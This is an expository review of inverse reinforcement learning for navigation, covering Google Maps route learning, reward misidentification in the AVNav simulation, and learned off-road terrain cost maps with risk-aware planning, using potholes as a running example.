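In these results, "route quality" means how closely routes match the ones people drove. It doesn't measure whether they arrived sooner, had a smoother ride or liked the route. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports "intuitive wins" for users in live experiments but gives no figures.

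The Google Maps study still seems to be the largest published application of IRL in a real-world setting, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) classifies its evidence as "emerging", partly because the evaluation is proprietary.

### What a recorded route reveals

Unlike the taxi model, Google's included the road surface. Barnes and colleagues list surface condition among the fixed properties of each road, and the hand-set penalties they started from discourage unpaved roads. Their example is paved versus unpaved, a much coarser distinction than whether a road has potholes. A fixed property also can't represent a pothole that opened last week.

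The values learned for individual road segments could indirectly reflect a pothole. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, so people drove through, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment. In Spokane, the map wrongly marked a road as drivable, and the model learned a large penalty for it. If enough drivers avoided a badly damaged street, the model would presumably learn a penalty for that street too.

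But a penalty like that isn't labelled with its cause, so the model would have no basis for predicting the same behaviour at a similar hole elsewhere. After a repair, the penalty would remain until Google retrained the model on newer trips. According to Barnes, Google computes the rewards for the whole road map in advance and stores them, so that a fast search can answer each request.

Route data also miss the most common response to a pothole, which is to swerve around it and carry on. They reflect a pothole only when a driver takes another street. A driver who swerves uses the same road segments as one who drives straight through, so both trips count as evidence that the street is acceptable. The route log does not show how much lane position or comfort either driver gave up.

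Drivers may choose a route for reasons unrelated to the road surface. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019), drivers left the suggested route when it used unfamiliar roads, made no sense to them or seemed unsuitable for driving. *Personalized Route Recommendation Based on User Habits for Vehicle Navigation* (2024) gives the example of someone who preferred a scenic road along a riverbank. Drivers may also stay on a bad road because they don't know of a better one, and a model trained on their trips will count this as tolerance for bad roads.

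Tran and colleagues make the same point about a driver who avoids a toll road. The driver may dislike the price, have a deadline at a child's school, lack access to a suitable vehicle, lack information or be avoiding congestion, or the GPS record may have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward can account for all six explanations. They recommend separating what is physically possible, what the traveller wants, how the traveller chooses and how the data were recorded. By that standard, the Nottingham correction is a fact about a gate, not a preference, and it was stored as a reward because the model had no other way to represent it.

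This matters more when conditions change than when the aim is to predict next week's trips on the same roads, where a reward can predict well even if it misidentifies why drivers chose their routes. Rawat and Rust note that economists, who use closely related mathematics, put more emphasis on predicting the effects of changes that haven't happened yet. If a street is resurfaced, for example, drivers should come back if they had been avoiding its potholes, but not if they had been avoiding its traffic. Tran and colleagues find that evidence from real interventions is still limited, as is evidence that learned rewards transfer from one road network to another.

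### When the app's suggestions become the training data

The drivers in Google's demonstrations had a navigation app running while they drove. Tran and colleagues object that a platform selected these routes, so the routes may not reflect what the population prefers.

An app's suggestions can reverse the preference inferred from drivers' trips. In the invented town, 60 of 100 drivers take Mill Street and 40 take Park Road when no app advises them. If an app suggests Park Road to everyone, and half of the drivers follow it without thinking while the other half choose as before, the log will contain 70 trips on Park Road and 30 on Mill Street. Maximum entropy IRL will infer that Park Road is better by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 units of reward, even though the drivers' own choices favoured Mill Street by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. An app that learns from this log will be even more likely to suggest Park Road.

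Simulations support one part of this loop. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying the share of vehicles that followed routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. At low shares, the number of road segments in use rose slightly. When every vehicle followed the suggestions, it fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome, compared with no vehicles following them. Unlike real drivers, the simulated drivers in the navigation group always followed the suggested route, and the study didn't train a new route model on the resulting trips. The matching rule implies that such training would make the model less likely to choose a road where it predicts some trips but the log contains none.

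The app doesn't completely determine which routes drivers take, since drivers in Nottingham used the gated road even though the app ranked the detour higher. The older planner used typical travel times based on past traffic, so some of its mismatches may come from drivers following the app's suggestions based on live conditions. Its 42.8% match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most people ignore the app.

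Personalised apps could make the feedback more direct. Mehta (2026), in *Waze's latest update is all about Gemini*, reports that Waze, which Google owns, is making its route recommendations more personal by learning drivers' habits, and Tesla plans to have its cars learn their owners' routes. Personalisation doesn't require IRL, as an app could favour roads the driver has used before. Either way, the app would treat a habit that began with its own suggestion as the driver's preference.

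A better log would record the suggested route as well as the one driven. Rejecting a suggestion takes some effort, so it is stronger evidence of a driver's preferences than following one. An app could also vary its suggestions at random among routes of similar length. If drivers consistently left Park Road when the app suggested it but stayed on Mill Street when the app suggested that, this would show a preference for Mill Street despite the app's influence. Engineers would still have to find out whether potholes were the reason.

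## A simulated route planner that should avoid potholes and accidents

Trip logs don't record why a driver took a road, but in a simulation researchers write the intended objective themselves, so they can check whether a program has learned it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) does this with AVNav, a small route-planning task in which potholes are one of the hazards. The training data contain a misleading pattern, and the paper tests a method for finding and correcting the mistakes such a pattern causes.

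### The AVNav task

AVNav describes each road segment by the car's current goal, the average speed, the number of potholes, the quality of the mobile network and the accident history. The intended reward encourages the car to reach its destination on roads with few potholes and few past accidents. It also favours a good mobile signal, which the paper treats as a matter of comfort. In the training data, however, roads with a good signal tend to have bad accident records.

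AVNav's reward is non-linear, but a linear version with invented weights can show the problem. Suppose the intended reward is −1 for each pothole, +1 for a good signal and −3 for a bad accident record, and that every training road has both the good signal and the bad accident record, or neither. The two together are worth −2, so any pair of weights that adds up to −2 fits the training routes. The table gives the scores of three roads without potholes.

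| Weight on signal | Weight on accidents | Signal and accidents | Signal only | Accidents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intended) | −3 (intended) | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All three rewards weight potholes correctly, but they lead to different choices between a safe road, which has a signal and no accidents, and a dangerous road, which has accidents and no signal. Under the intended reward, the car should accept up to four potholes to take the safe road. Under the last reward, it would accept a pothole to take the dangerous road.

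### Learning from ranked routes

The learner in AVNav trains on pairs of routes, each with a label for the better one. The probability of the whole dataset D under a reward R is

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

The product runs over all the pairs. In each pair, τ₁ is the better route and τ₂ the worse one, R(τ) is the total reward along a route, and β sets how reliably the labels follow the reward. With β = 1, a route that scores two units more than the other should be labeled the better one 88% of the time. This is the maximum entropy formula with only two routes, so the algorithm doesn't have to add up the probabilities of every route across a city.

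Most IRL methods assume that the driver chose well compared with everything else they could have done. A ranking compares only two routes, and both may be bad. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, the ranking method used as the baseline in AVNav, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They argue that ordinary IRL limits the learner to the demonstrator's level of skill because it looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations. A reward that explains why some attempts were better than others can help the learner outperform the best of them. On video games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Rankings also rule out the all-zero reward, because it gives both routes in every pair the same score.

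However, someone has to supply the labels, which a taxi log doesn't include. Brown and colleagues could rank their simulated robots' attempts using the true reward. Rankings alone also don't break a spurious correlation, since every ranking of the training routes fits all three rows of the table equally well.

### Four rewards that fit the same stops

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car approaching a pedestrian walking two dogs. In the training data, the driver always stops for people crossing with dogs. Dogs seldom cross a road alone, so the data may contain no example. At least four rewards are consistent with the data, and they assign the same penalty for not stopping for the dog walker. Taken literally, they make the car behave as follows.

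| Reward for stopping for | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stops | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

A recording of a loose dog would rule out the first two rewards, but researchers would have to wait for a dog to get loose or stage the scene. The paper points out that some demonstrations are impractical or dangerous to arrange.

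### Asking for the reason behind a reward

The paper's method, REVEALE (reward verification and learning using explanations), starts from the most probable reward given the rankings. A tester picks a situation from the training data and asks for an explanation of the reward there. The program returns the reward and a feature attribution, a number for each feature showing how much it contributed to the reward.

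A later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024), gives made-up attribution figures for the dog walker: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for there being an object at all. The low figure for dogs is a warning that the car might not stop for a dog alone. The tester finds this by asking about a familiar situation, a person with dogs, without needing to think of a loose dog beforehand.

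REVEALE can calculate attributions in three ways:

- The gradient shows how much the reward would change if a feature increased slightly, and in which direction.
- A saliency map gives the size of that change without its sign.
- LIME, a general tool for explaining machine-learning models, fits a simple linear formula to the rewards of similar situations and reports its weights.

The tester approves or rejects the explanation. A tester who rejects it can write out the correct attribution, but Mahmud and colleagues expect this to be hard outside simple tasks. More realistically, the program can draw another plausible reward and show its explanation too, and the tester can pick the better of the two.

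In the linear example, suppose the program has learned the last row of the first table, with −2 on signal and 0 on accidents. The tester sees that a good signal counts against a road and rejects the explanation. The program then offers the middle row, with 0 and −2, which the tester prefers. The learned weights must now be closer to the preferred pair than to the rejected one. Since the two weights have to add up to −2, the weight on signal must be above −1. This allows the intended value of +1, but also −0.5, which would still steer the car away from roads with good coverage. If the tester next prefers a pair with +1.5 on signal to the pair with 0, the weight on signal must be above 0.75.

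The program combines the answers, C, with the rankings by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

For a linear reward, P(C | R) is zero if R conflicts with any answer and the same positive number otherwise. AVNav's reward is a four-layer neural network, for which the exact calculation would take too long. Training instead minimises the sum of two penalties, one for scoring the worse route in a pair too high and one for producing explanations that resemble the rejected one more than the preferred one. The program then explains its new reward, and the cycle repeats until the tester approves every explanation.

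### What the explanations changed

Mahmud and colleagues generated training routes by solving a set of planning problems imperfectly. They tested the learned rewards on problems with different starting points and different locations for the risky areas. In AVNav, every learner had 1,024 trajectories, and those that used ranked explanations also had 256 pairs of explanations. The averages cover 60 random seeds, each with a new dataset.

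| Information used in AVNav | Average reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked routes only (T-REX) | −6.20 | −24.0 |
| Routes and ranked LIME explanations | −5.07 | −5.5 |
| Routes and ranked saliency maps | −4.51 | −4.8 |
| Routes and ranked gradients | −4.41 | −4.7 |
| Routes and exact gradients | −4.08 | −4.5 |
| The true reward | −3.58 | not given |

Ranked gradients closed about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the best possible average, and improved the worst case far more. A planner searches for the route with the highest learned score, so it tends to find the roads that a faulty reward overrates. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed this effect more generally in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Optimising a wrong reward took their programs away from the situations in the training data and into ones where the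 learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

The baseline's fault would have been hard to notice before the test, because every method predicted the rankings of the training trajectories almost perfectly. When the researchers varied the dataset from 2 to 2,048 trajectories, accuracy in the test problems stopped improving at 128 trajectories for linear rewards and at 1,024 for neural networks, because extra routes from the same source contained nothing about the new situations.

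AVNav was also the hardest of the paper's five tasks for the new method. With ranked gradients, the average reward came within 1% of the best possible in the other four tasks but was still 23% worse in AVNav. Saliency maps did almost as well as gradients there, which is puzzling because they can't show whether a good signal counts for or against a road. Perhaps the rankings had already provided most of that information. In DogWalk, a simulated version of the dogs example, the lack of that information lowered the average reward from −4.19 with rankings alone to −15.6 with saliency maps. Adding explanations can therefore leave a car with a worse reward than before.

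An earlier workshop version, *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), suggests that the striking worst-case figure is partly due to how the researchers built the task. In that version, AVNav included the length of each road instead of the current goal. Ranked gradients raised the average from −29.30 to −26.25, closing a similar share of the gap to the best possible −24.00 as in the later version. But the worst case improved only from −31.5 to −27.9, and ranked LIME explanations hardly helped.

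Neither version reports how many potholes the car hit. The 2023 conference paper reports how often the car avoided risky places for three of its tasks, but not for AVNav. The planted correlation concerns the signal and accidents, so most of the improvement probably came from those two features, and the pothole weight was probably about right from the start.

### Who could be the tester?

The experiments used simulated feedback, with no human participants, and the theory assumes that every answer is correct. This assumption matters a lot for linear rewards, because one wrong answer permanently reduces the intended reward's probability to zero. The paper's linear tasks used 64 ranked pairs, and a tester who is right 95% of the time would get all 64 right in only about 4% of attempts. The neural-network version tolerates errors better, since a wrong answer adds a penalty without excluding any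 reward. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) list guarantees that allow for an inaccurate tester as future work.

Some of the paper's theoretical results also assume that the tester can give exact explanations. The paper proves that one exact gradient explanation removes all ambiguity about a linear reward, because the gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. But a tester who could write down that list would not need IRL. An exact saliency map does not determine the signs of the weights, so in the example with three weights it would leave eight possible rewards.

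The result for ranked explanations is more useful. On average, each random pair halves the set of possible rewards, so removing x% of them takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

pairs. Seven pairs should remove more than 99%. The experiments needed many more to reach their best accuracy, 64 for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks. The paper itself warns that the formula treats explanations as random directions, which real ones may not be.

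People may not be able to give these answers. The paper requires only that the tester can reason about rewards, for instance by recognising which feature makes a situation good or bad. Most people could probably say that accidents are bad and a phone signal is good, but they would find it harder to say whether +1.5 and −3.5 are closer to their own view than 0 and −2. Most comparisons late in the process would look like that.

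REVEALE also can't add a feature that the designers left out of the feature list. AVNav's designers included potholes, so an explanation can show whether potholes have the right weight. An explanation can do this even for a feature that never varies in the training data. In LavaLand, which comes from research on inverse reward design (treating a hand-written reward as a clue to the intended one), the lava indicator is always off during training, but an explanation can still reveal that lava has no weight.

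The baseline was at a disadvantage because it received more routes of the same kind, while REVEALE received a new kind of information. A fairer test would give the baseline a few pairs of routes chosen to separate signal coverage from accidents, such as a quiet road with good coverage and a dangerous one without it. A person could rank these safely on a screen without driving them. Someone would first have to suspect that coverage and accidents were correlated, though, and REVEALE's advantage is that its questions don't require this suspicion.

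### Other ways to check a learned reward

Brown, Schneider and Niekum took a different approach in 2021 with value alignment verification, which tests a finished robot with as few questions as possible. The questions are about the robot's reward weights, the values it assigns to situations or its ranking of trajectories. Mahmud and colleagues rightly object that this can detect a misaligned reward but can't correct it. Their claim that it also can't verify behaviour in new situations seems too strong, because Brown, Schneider and Niekum proved that under certain conditions a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. A replication study, *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, extended the approach to non-linear rewards, but only in gridworlds.

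Another option is to show people behaviour instead of numbers for each feature. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) pairs a path with an alternative that starts from the same point, and gives the learned reward of each. In its illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves towards the next lane gets +2, so a viewer can guess that the reward discourages swerving. For potholes, the pair could be a path through one and a path around it.

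Wehner and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rescue from a burning building, with a neural network in place of the human viewer. After 800 such pairs, the network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. Wehner and colleagues conclude that the explanations are informative but leave parts of the reward unexplained. They didn't test whether people would learn as much.

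Engineers can also test an explanation by changing the feature it names. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for rewards that score a language model's answers. It strengthens the supposedly decisive property in the lower-scoring answer, weakens it in the higher-scoring one, and checks whether both scores move as expected. In AVNav, engineers would improve a road's signal, leave its accident record unchanged, and check whether the reward rises. This test is easy with only five inputs, and it would immediately catch the error in the last row of the first table.

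People might find it easier to give a reason in words. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to handle the larger of two cubes. For a given task, the larger cube always had the same colour in training, and the researchers swapped the colours in the test. Each comparison between trajectories came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, splits the learned description of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the first part to account for the preference.

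When the learner worked from camera images and trained on two tasks, the standard method chose the right trajectory in only 17% of the colour-swapped tests for picking up a cube, much worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned to use the colour. With reasons, accuracy rose to 71%. When the learner used the simulator's own measurements instead, reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy to 78%, from 54% without any. Raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the methods without this split, much as extra routes did nothing for T-REX. However, a program wrote the reasons, and they were always true.

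Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, again used language for route planning, this time on real road maps from OpenStreetMap. A user might ask for a safe, scenic drive with no hurry. A language model turns the request into weights on ten properties of a route, and the user's choices between pairs of routes then refine those weights. A learner that used only the choices eventually predicted new choices almost as well as MAPLE, but its weights remained far from the true ones. As in AVNav, accurate predictions were weak evidence that the system had learned the right objective.

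The study's simulated users could judge about 64% of the route pairs overall, but only 43% of the pairs the algorithm rated most informative, which tended to be difficult. When a language model screened out pairs that looked too hard, the share rose to 58%. None of the ten properties describes the road surface, so the system would have to learn a new one for a user who wrote "avoid potholes".

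## Terrain costs learned from human paths over rough ground

AVNav's planner is given the number of potholes on each road, but a vehicle crossing a field must work out which ground to avoid using only laser readings and camera images. Off-road vehicles usually do this with a cost map, a grid that assigns a cost to crossing each cell of the surrounding ground. Cost maps are closer to the everyday pothole problem than route choice is, because the grid can show a single hole and the planner can steer around it.

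### From sensor readings to a path

Software sorts the laser points into cells, typically 25 to 50 centimetres across, and computes features for each cell, such as height, slope and roughness. A cost function turns each cell's features into one number, and the planner searches for the path to the goal with the lowest total cost.

Early outdoor robots classified ground only as passable or impassable. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, explain why this fails in rough country, where slopes, ditches and vegetation range from trivial to impossible to cross. A vehicle may have to decide how much dense vegetation to push through to avoid a small ditch.

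A human path can train these costs much as taxi trips trained the road costs. The program plans its own path between the human's start and finish, then raises the cost of ground that its path crosses more than the human's and lowers the cost of ground that the human's path crosses more. Cells on both paths cancel out.

Suppose a field has only grass and a ditch, and both start at a cost of 1 per cell. The planner goes straight across four cells of grass and one of ditch, for a total of 5. The human goes around, over eight cells of grass. In each round, a terrain's cost rises by 0.02 for every extra cell of it on the planner's path and falls by 0.02 for every extra cell on the human's, so the ditch gains 0.02 and grass loses 0.08. After nine rounds, the ditch costs 1.18 and grass 0.28. The straight path now costs 2.30 and the detour 2.24, so the planner takes the detour too and training stops.

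### Three kilometres of demonstrations for Crusher

Silver and colleagues used this approach on Crusher, a driverless vehicle designed for rough country. Engineers had spent more than three years adjusting its original cost function by hand. They recorded 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, which the researchers estimate took hundreds of hours. The demonstrations took a few hours, with operators driving Crusher about 3 km by remote control.

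The learning algorithm, LEARCH, trains a small model to predict from a cell's features whether its cost should rise or fall, so the changes also apply to similar ground elsewhere. It is a maximum margin method, which tries to make the human's path cost less than any other path by a margin that is larger for paths that differ more from the human's.

The researchers compared four cost functions over more than 150 km, with 295 trials for each. The stop counts in the table are the reported averages multiplied by 295.

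| Cost function | Average commanded speed | Safety stops per trial | Approximate stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 3.24 m/s | 0.027 | 8 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 m/s | 0.054 | 16 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 m/s | 0.034 | 10 |
| Learned with the local planner, demonstrations adjusted to its manoeuvres | 3.39 m/s | 0.030 | 9 |

The last version's clearest advantage over the hand-tuned one was that it took less human effort. It was also significantly faster and drew less motor current. Its rate of safety stops was not significantly different, but eight or nine events are too few to show that the two were equally safe.

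The second row shows that a learned reward does not always transfer easily between planners, because the learned costs depended partly on the planner used in training. The long-range planner ignores limits on how the vehicle can turn, so fairly low obstacle costs were enough for it to reproduce the human paths. Those costs were too low for the planner that steered Crusher, and safety stops doubled.

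Small errors in the example paths also distorted the learned costs. Two of the paths that the researchers drew on an overhead map passed slightly too close to trees, which kept the learned cost of trees low. Letting the program adjust each path within a narrow corridor roughly tripled that cost. Drivers who clip the edge of a pothole by a few centimetres could keep the learned cost of potholes too low in the same way.

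Silver and colleagues also learned costs from satellite images, using paths that people drew on screen. For a 2 km² site, drawing the paths took 12 minutes, while classifying the terrain and tuning its costs took an hour. The learned map predicted a separate set of human paths better than the tuned map did. Crusher used such maps to drive more than 600 km in sponsor-monitored tests.

### A golf cart on walkways and cycle lanes

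The next step was to learn the features with a neural network. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) combined maximum entropy IRL with a network that turns a grid of laser measurements directly into costs. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart around the walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. The recordings covered more than 120 km and supplied over 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long.

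The researchers compared their networks with the hand-made cost map they already used on their vehicles. That map wrongly rejected 44.1% of the paths that people had driven, against 20.6% for the best network. Neither accepted any of the artificial collision paths in the test, but the researchers had set the network's threshold to achieve this, so its result isn't independent evidence of safety. The network also performed better when one laser scanner was tilted by about one degree, rejecting 52.5% of the driven paths, against 97.1% for the hand-made map.

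The learned costs were blurred around obstacles. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to drivers keeping to the middle of the path, which left the network few examples near the edges to learn from. They suggest adding artificial collisions as examples of what not to do.

Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, identify a more general gap, which is that cells visited by neither the human nor the planner provide no training signal. The network still has to assign them costs based on their similarity to ground nearer the recorded paths, and the resulting maps contained false obstacles.

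The length of the demonstrations also affected the costs. All the learned maps showed extra obstacles starting about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrations. Only the planner's paths went beyond that distance, so training raised the costs there. Laser points are also sparser there, and the network may have learned to treat sparse points as a sign of danger.

To fix this, they first trained the network to reproduce the hand-made cost map, which gives a target for every cell, and then refined it with human driving. This brought its predictions closer to the human paths, with an average distance score of 0.182, compared with 0.218 without the first stage and 0.286 for the hand-made map. The hand-made map could mark slopes as obstacles and stairs as drivable ground. In the examples shown, the refined network got both right, despite its initial training on that map.

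### Hazards that good drivers never enter

In the ditch example, training stopped when the ditch cost 4.2 times as much as a cell of grass, a value determined by the length of the detour. The human accepted four extra cells of grass to avoid the ditch, which shows that the ditch is worse than four cells of grass but not how much worse. If the detour around the next ditch takes five extra cells, the planner will drive into the ditch.

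A required margin raises the cost further, but the designers choose the margin. In maximum entropy IRL, if no recorded driver enters a ditch, the model keeps predicting slightly too many entries, so the ditch's cost can instead rise without limit. The final value then depends on when training stops or how strongly the program penalises large costs. In both cases, something other than the demonstrations determines the ditch's cost.

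*Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019), is the closest of these studies to the pothole problem because its hazards were pits in the road. The researchers had 2,388 laser maps of off-road scenes and trained four cost functions on 320 scenes each. The first was trained on ordinary driving on straight, flat roads. Paths planned with it went straight across pits in the test scenes, because nothing in its training had distinguished pits from the road.

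A second cost function, learned from real drives around pits, assigned pits a high cost, and the resulting planned paths avoided them. The other two were learned from invented paths for a hypothetical vehicle that could cross pits. One set of paths crossed only the pits that blocked the way, and the other crossed every pit on the road. Both of these cost functions assigned pits a lower cost than flat road.

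For the first of those sets, the lower cost for pits looks like a misaligned reward. Someone who crosses a pit only when it blocks the way presumably tolerates pits rather than seeking them out. A planner that assigns pits a lower cost than flat road may steer towards them. Zhu and colleagues present the result as evidence that their method can learn different behaviours. They measured how closely the planned paths matched the demonstrations, but did not report how many pits the paths hit.

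Systems can also learn how bad contact would be by measuring it. *DGT-Map* (2026) learns costs from the disturbance a vehicle's own sensors record, and gives each place a different cost for each direction of travel and vehicle type. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes a related system, METAVerse, which links ground shape and vehicle speed to vertical acceleration and updates its costs while driving.

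Learning from measured jolts would work for shallow potholes, which cars hit often. For severe hazards, Silver and colleagues point out that a robot can learn from experience that something is an obstacle only by driving into it. Measuring a jolt also doesn't determine how much delay is acceptable to avoid it, so human choices or a designer's judgement must still supply that trade-off.

### Planning for the bad tail

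If several costs fit the demonstrations, a vehicle can keep all of them and plan cautiously. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) trained 16 neural networks on the same driving. Their costs tend to be similar on familiar ground and to differ on ground such as slopes and tall grass. The vehicle combines the 16 costs for each map cell using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the outcomes worse than a chosen cutoff.

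Suppose three networks assign costs of 1, 2 and 9 to a patch of tall grass, and all assign a cost of 6 to the trail around it.

| Setting | Costs averaged | Cost of the grass | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level 0 | 1, 2 and 9 | 4 | Through the grass |
| CVaR at level 1/3 | 2 and 9 | 5.5 | Through the grass |
| CVaR at level 2/3 | 9 | 9 | Around by the trail |

Negative levels average the lowest costs instead and make the vehicle bolder.

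The networks learned from about an hour of driving. The researchers then ran an all-terrain vehicle over a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh, and a safety driver intervened when it was about to hit something or missed a waypoint. The vehicle needed seven interventions with a standard map that treats tall objects as obstacles. With the learned maps, it needed four at the bold setting of −0.9, three at 0 and four at the cautious setting of 0.9.

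Learning from people therefore seems to have helped, but the cautious setting did not reduce interventions further. The cautious vehicle also drove 6% farther and 5% slower than the neutral one, partly because it went around grass about 25 cm high that the neutral one drove through. Triest and colleagues leave the choice of risk level as an open problem.

Some of the extra caution may come from applying CVaR to each cell separately. Suppose three networks give one cell costs of 1, 2 and 9 and the next cell 9, 2 and 1. Taking the worst cost in each cell gives 18 for crossing both, but no network predicts a total above 10. A planner that scored whole paths under each network would avoid this exaggeration but need more computation.

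The 16 networks can also all make the same mistake. If the recordings contain no pits, every network may give a pit the same low cost as flat road, and planning with the highest of the 16 costs won't help. Disagreement among the networks is useful evidence of a gap in the training data, but they can also agree where there is a gap.

### A limit on how badly a policy might do

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much worse a policy could be than the best policy for the demonstrator's unknown reward. They use Bayesian IRL to sample many plausible rewards, calculate the policy's loss under each, then sort the losses and examine those near the worst. They must first fix the scale of the reward weights, because doubling every weight would double the loss.

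Value at risk is the loss at a chosen percentile, whereas CVaR averages the losses beyond it. With 100 sampled rewards, the 95th smallest loss estimates the 95th percentile. Their formula uses the 99th smallest instead, which gives 95% confidence that the percentile is not underestimated. If the bound is too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations before deployment.

The absolute worst case, by contrast, assumes a reward that puts all the weight on the feature where the policy and the demonstrator differ most. The demonstrations may make such a reward very unlikely, so the bound is often too pessimistic to be useful. In a grid world and a driving simulation, the new bounds were tighter and more accurate. However, like other results from Bayesian IRL, they depend on the prior, which matters most for hazards such as ditches that drivers always avoid.

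This measure also counts needless caution as a loss. In the tall-grass example, if the grass costs 1, 2 or 9, driving through loses 0, 0 or 3 respectively, and taking the trail loses 5, 4 or 0. In the worst third of cases for each option, driving through loses 3 and the trail loses 5, so this measure favours driving through, while CVaR at level 2/3 favours the trail. Planning on the worst losses protects against pointless detours as well as damage. An engineer who wants to limit damage to a wheel might still prefer to plan on the worst costs.

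### Snow, cones and the price of caution

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct recent test of risk-aware IRL off road. It uses about four hours of expert driving from all four seasons. Its network predicts a range of possible costs for each cell, along with a safe speed. The network also learns to fill in ground that the sensors can't yet see by comparing its guesses with what the vehicle observed later in the same drive.

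The researchers tested it on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, on a snowy course about 1.4 km long with vegetation and man-made obstacles. The first column of figures in the table shows how many interventions the researchers classed as collisions.

| Planner | Collisions | All interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned costs with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
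| Hand-designed cost formula, weights tuned by IRL | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned costs, unseen ground not filled in | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

The most informative case was a group of cones blocking the trail. The training data contained no cones, and the learned costs led the vehicle to plan a path through them unless CVaR was used. With CVaR, uncertainty about the cones raised their cost enough for the vehicle to go around through the grass. Unlike the flat-road map in the pit study, the network detected that something was unfamiliar.

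Caution reduced speed by 6%. The simpler hand-designed formula was the fastest of the four and needed no more interventions than the cautious planner, so the main evidence for learned costs on this course is the one collision avoided. With so few events, any of these differences could be due to chance. Triest and colleagues say their method needs testing on other vehicles and in other environments.

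Their system plans only within the 100-metre-wide area it maps. For longer trips, *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) presents a dataset that pairs maps of about 1,244 km² with 1,130 km of driven GPS tracks. In field tests, its planner's routes were within 5.5% of the length of human routes. That is a good result for finding a route, but length doesn't measure how rough the ride was.

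Caution has fewer drawbacks if the vehicle can resolve the uncertainty that prompted it. *ProTrav* (2026) estimates the uncertainty in ground height and propagates it to the terrain cost. For a pothole full of water, this would represent uncertainty about its depth. A better sensor reading might resolve that, but not uncertainty about how much delay the hole justifies.

A vehicle that treats all unfamiliar ground as dangerous could also get stuck with a good path in front of it. Triest and colleagues address this by adjusting the risk level to speed. The planner gradually accepts less risk when the vehicle is going fast and more when it is going slowly, so that harmless grass won't hold it up for long. But the rule responds only to speed, so the planner will also accept more risk when the vehicle has slowed down because every way ahead is dangerous.

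## Driving in traffic: a highway simulator and the Las Vegas Strip

Hazards in traffic move, unlike most of those an off-road vehicle encounters. Abbeel and Ng argued in 2004 that replaying an expert's path would not work on a highway because the pattern of cars is different each time. They tested their IRL method on a simulated highway. In 2022, engineers at Motional, a self-driving company in the Hyundai Motor Group, took an IRL planner onto the Las Vegas Strip.

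### Matching a driver's averages

Abbeel and Ng describe a policy by its feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature when a car follows that policy:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If the reward is w·φ(s), a policy π earns an average total reward of w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same average reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the human's feature expectations can do as well as the human without finding the right weights.

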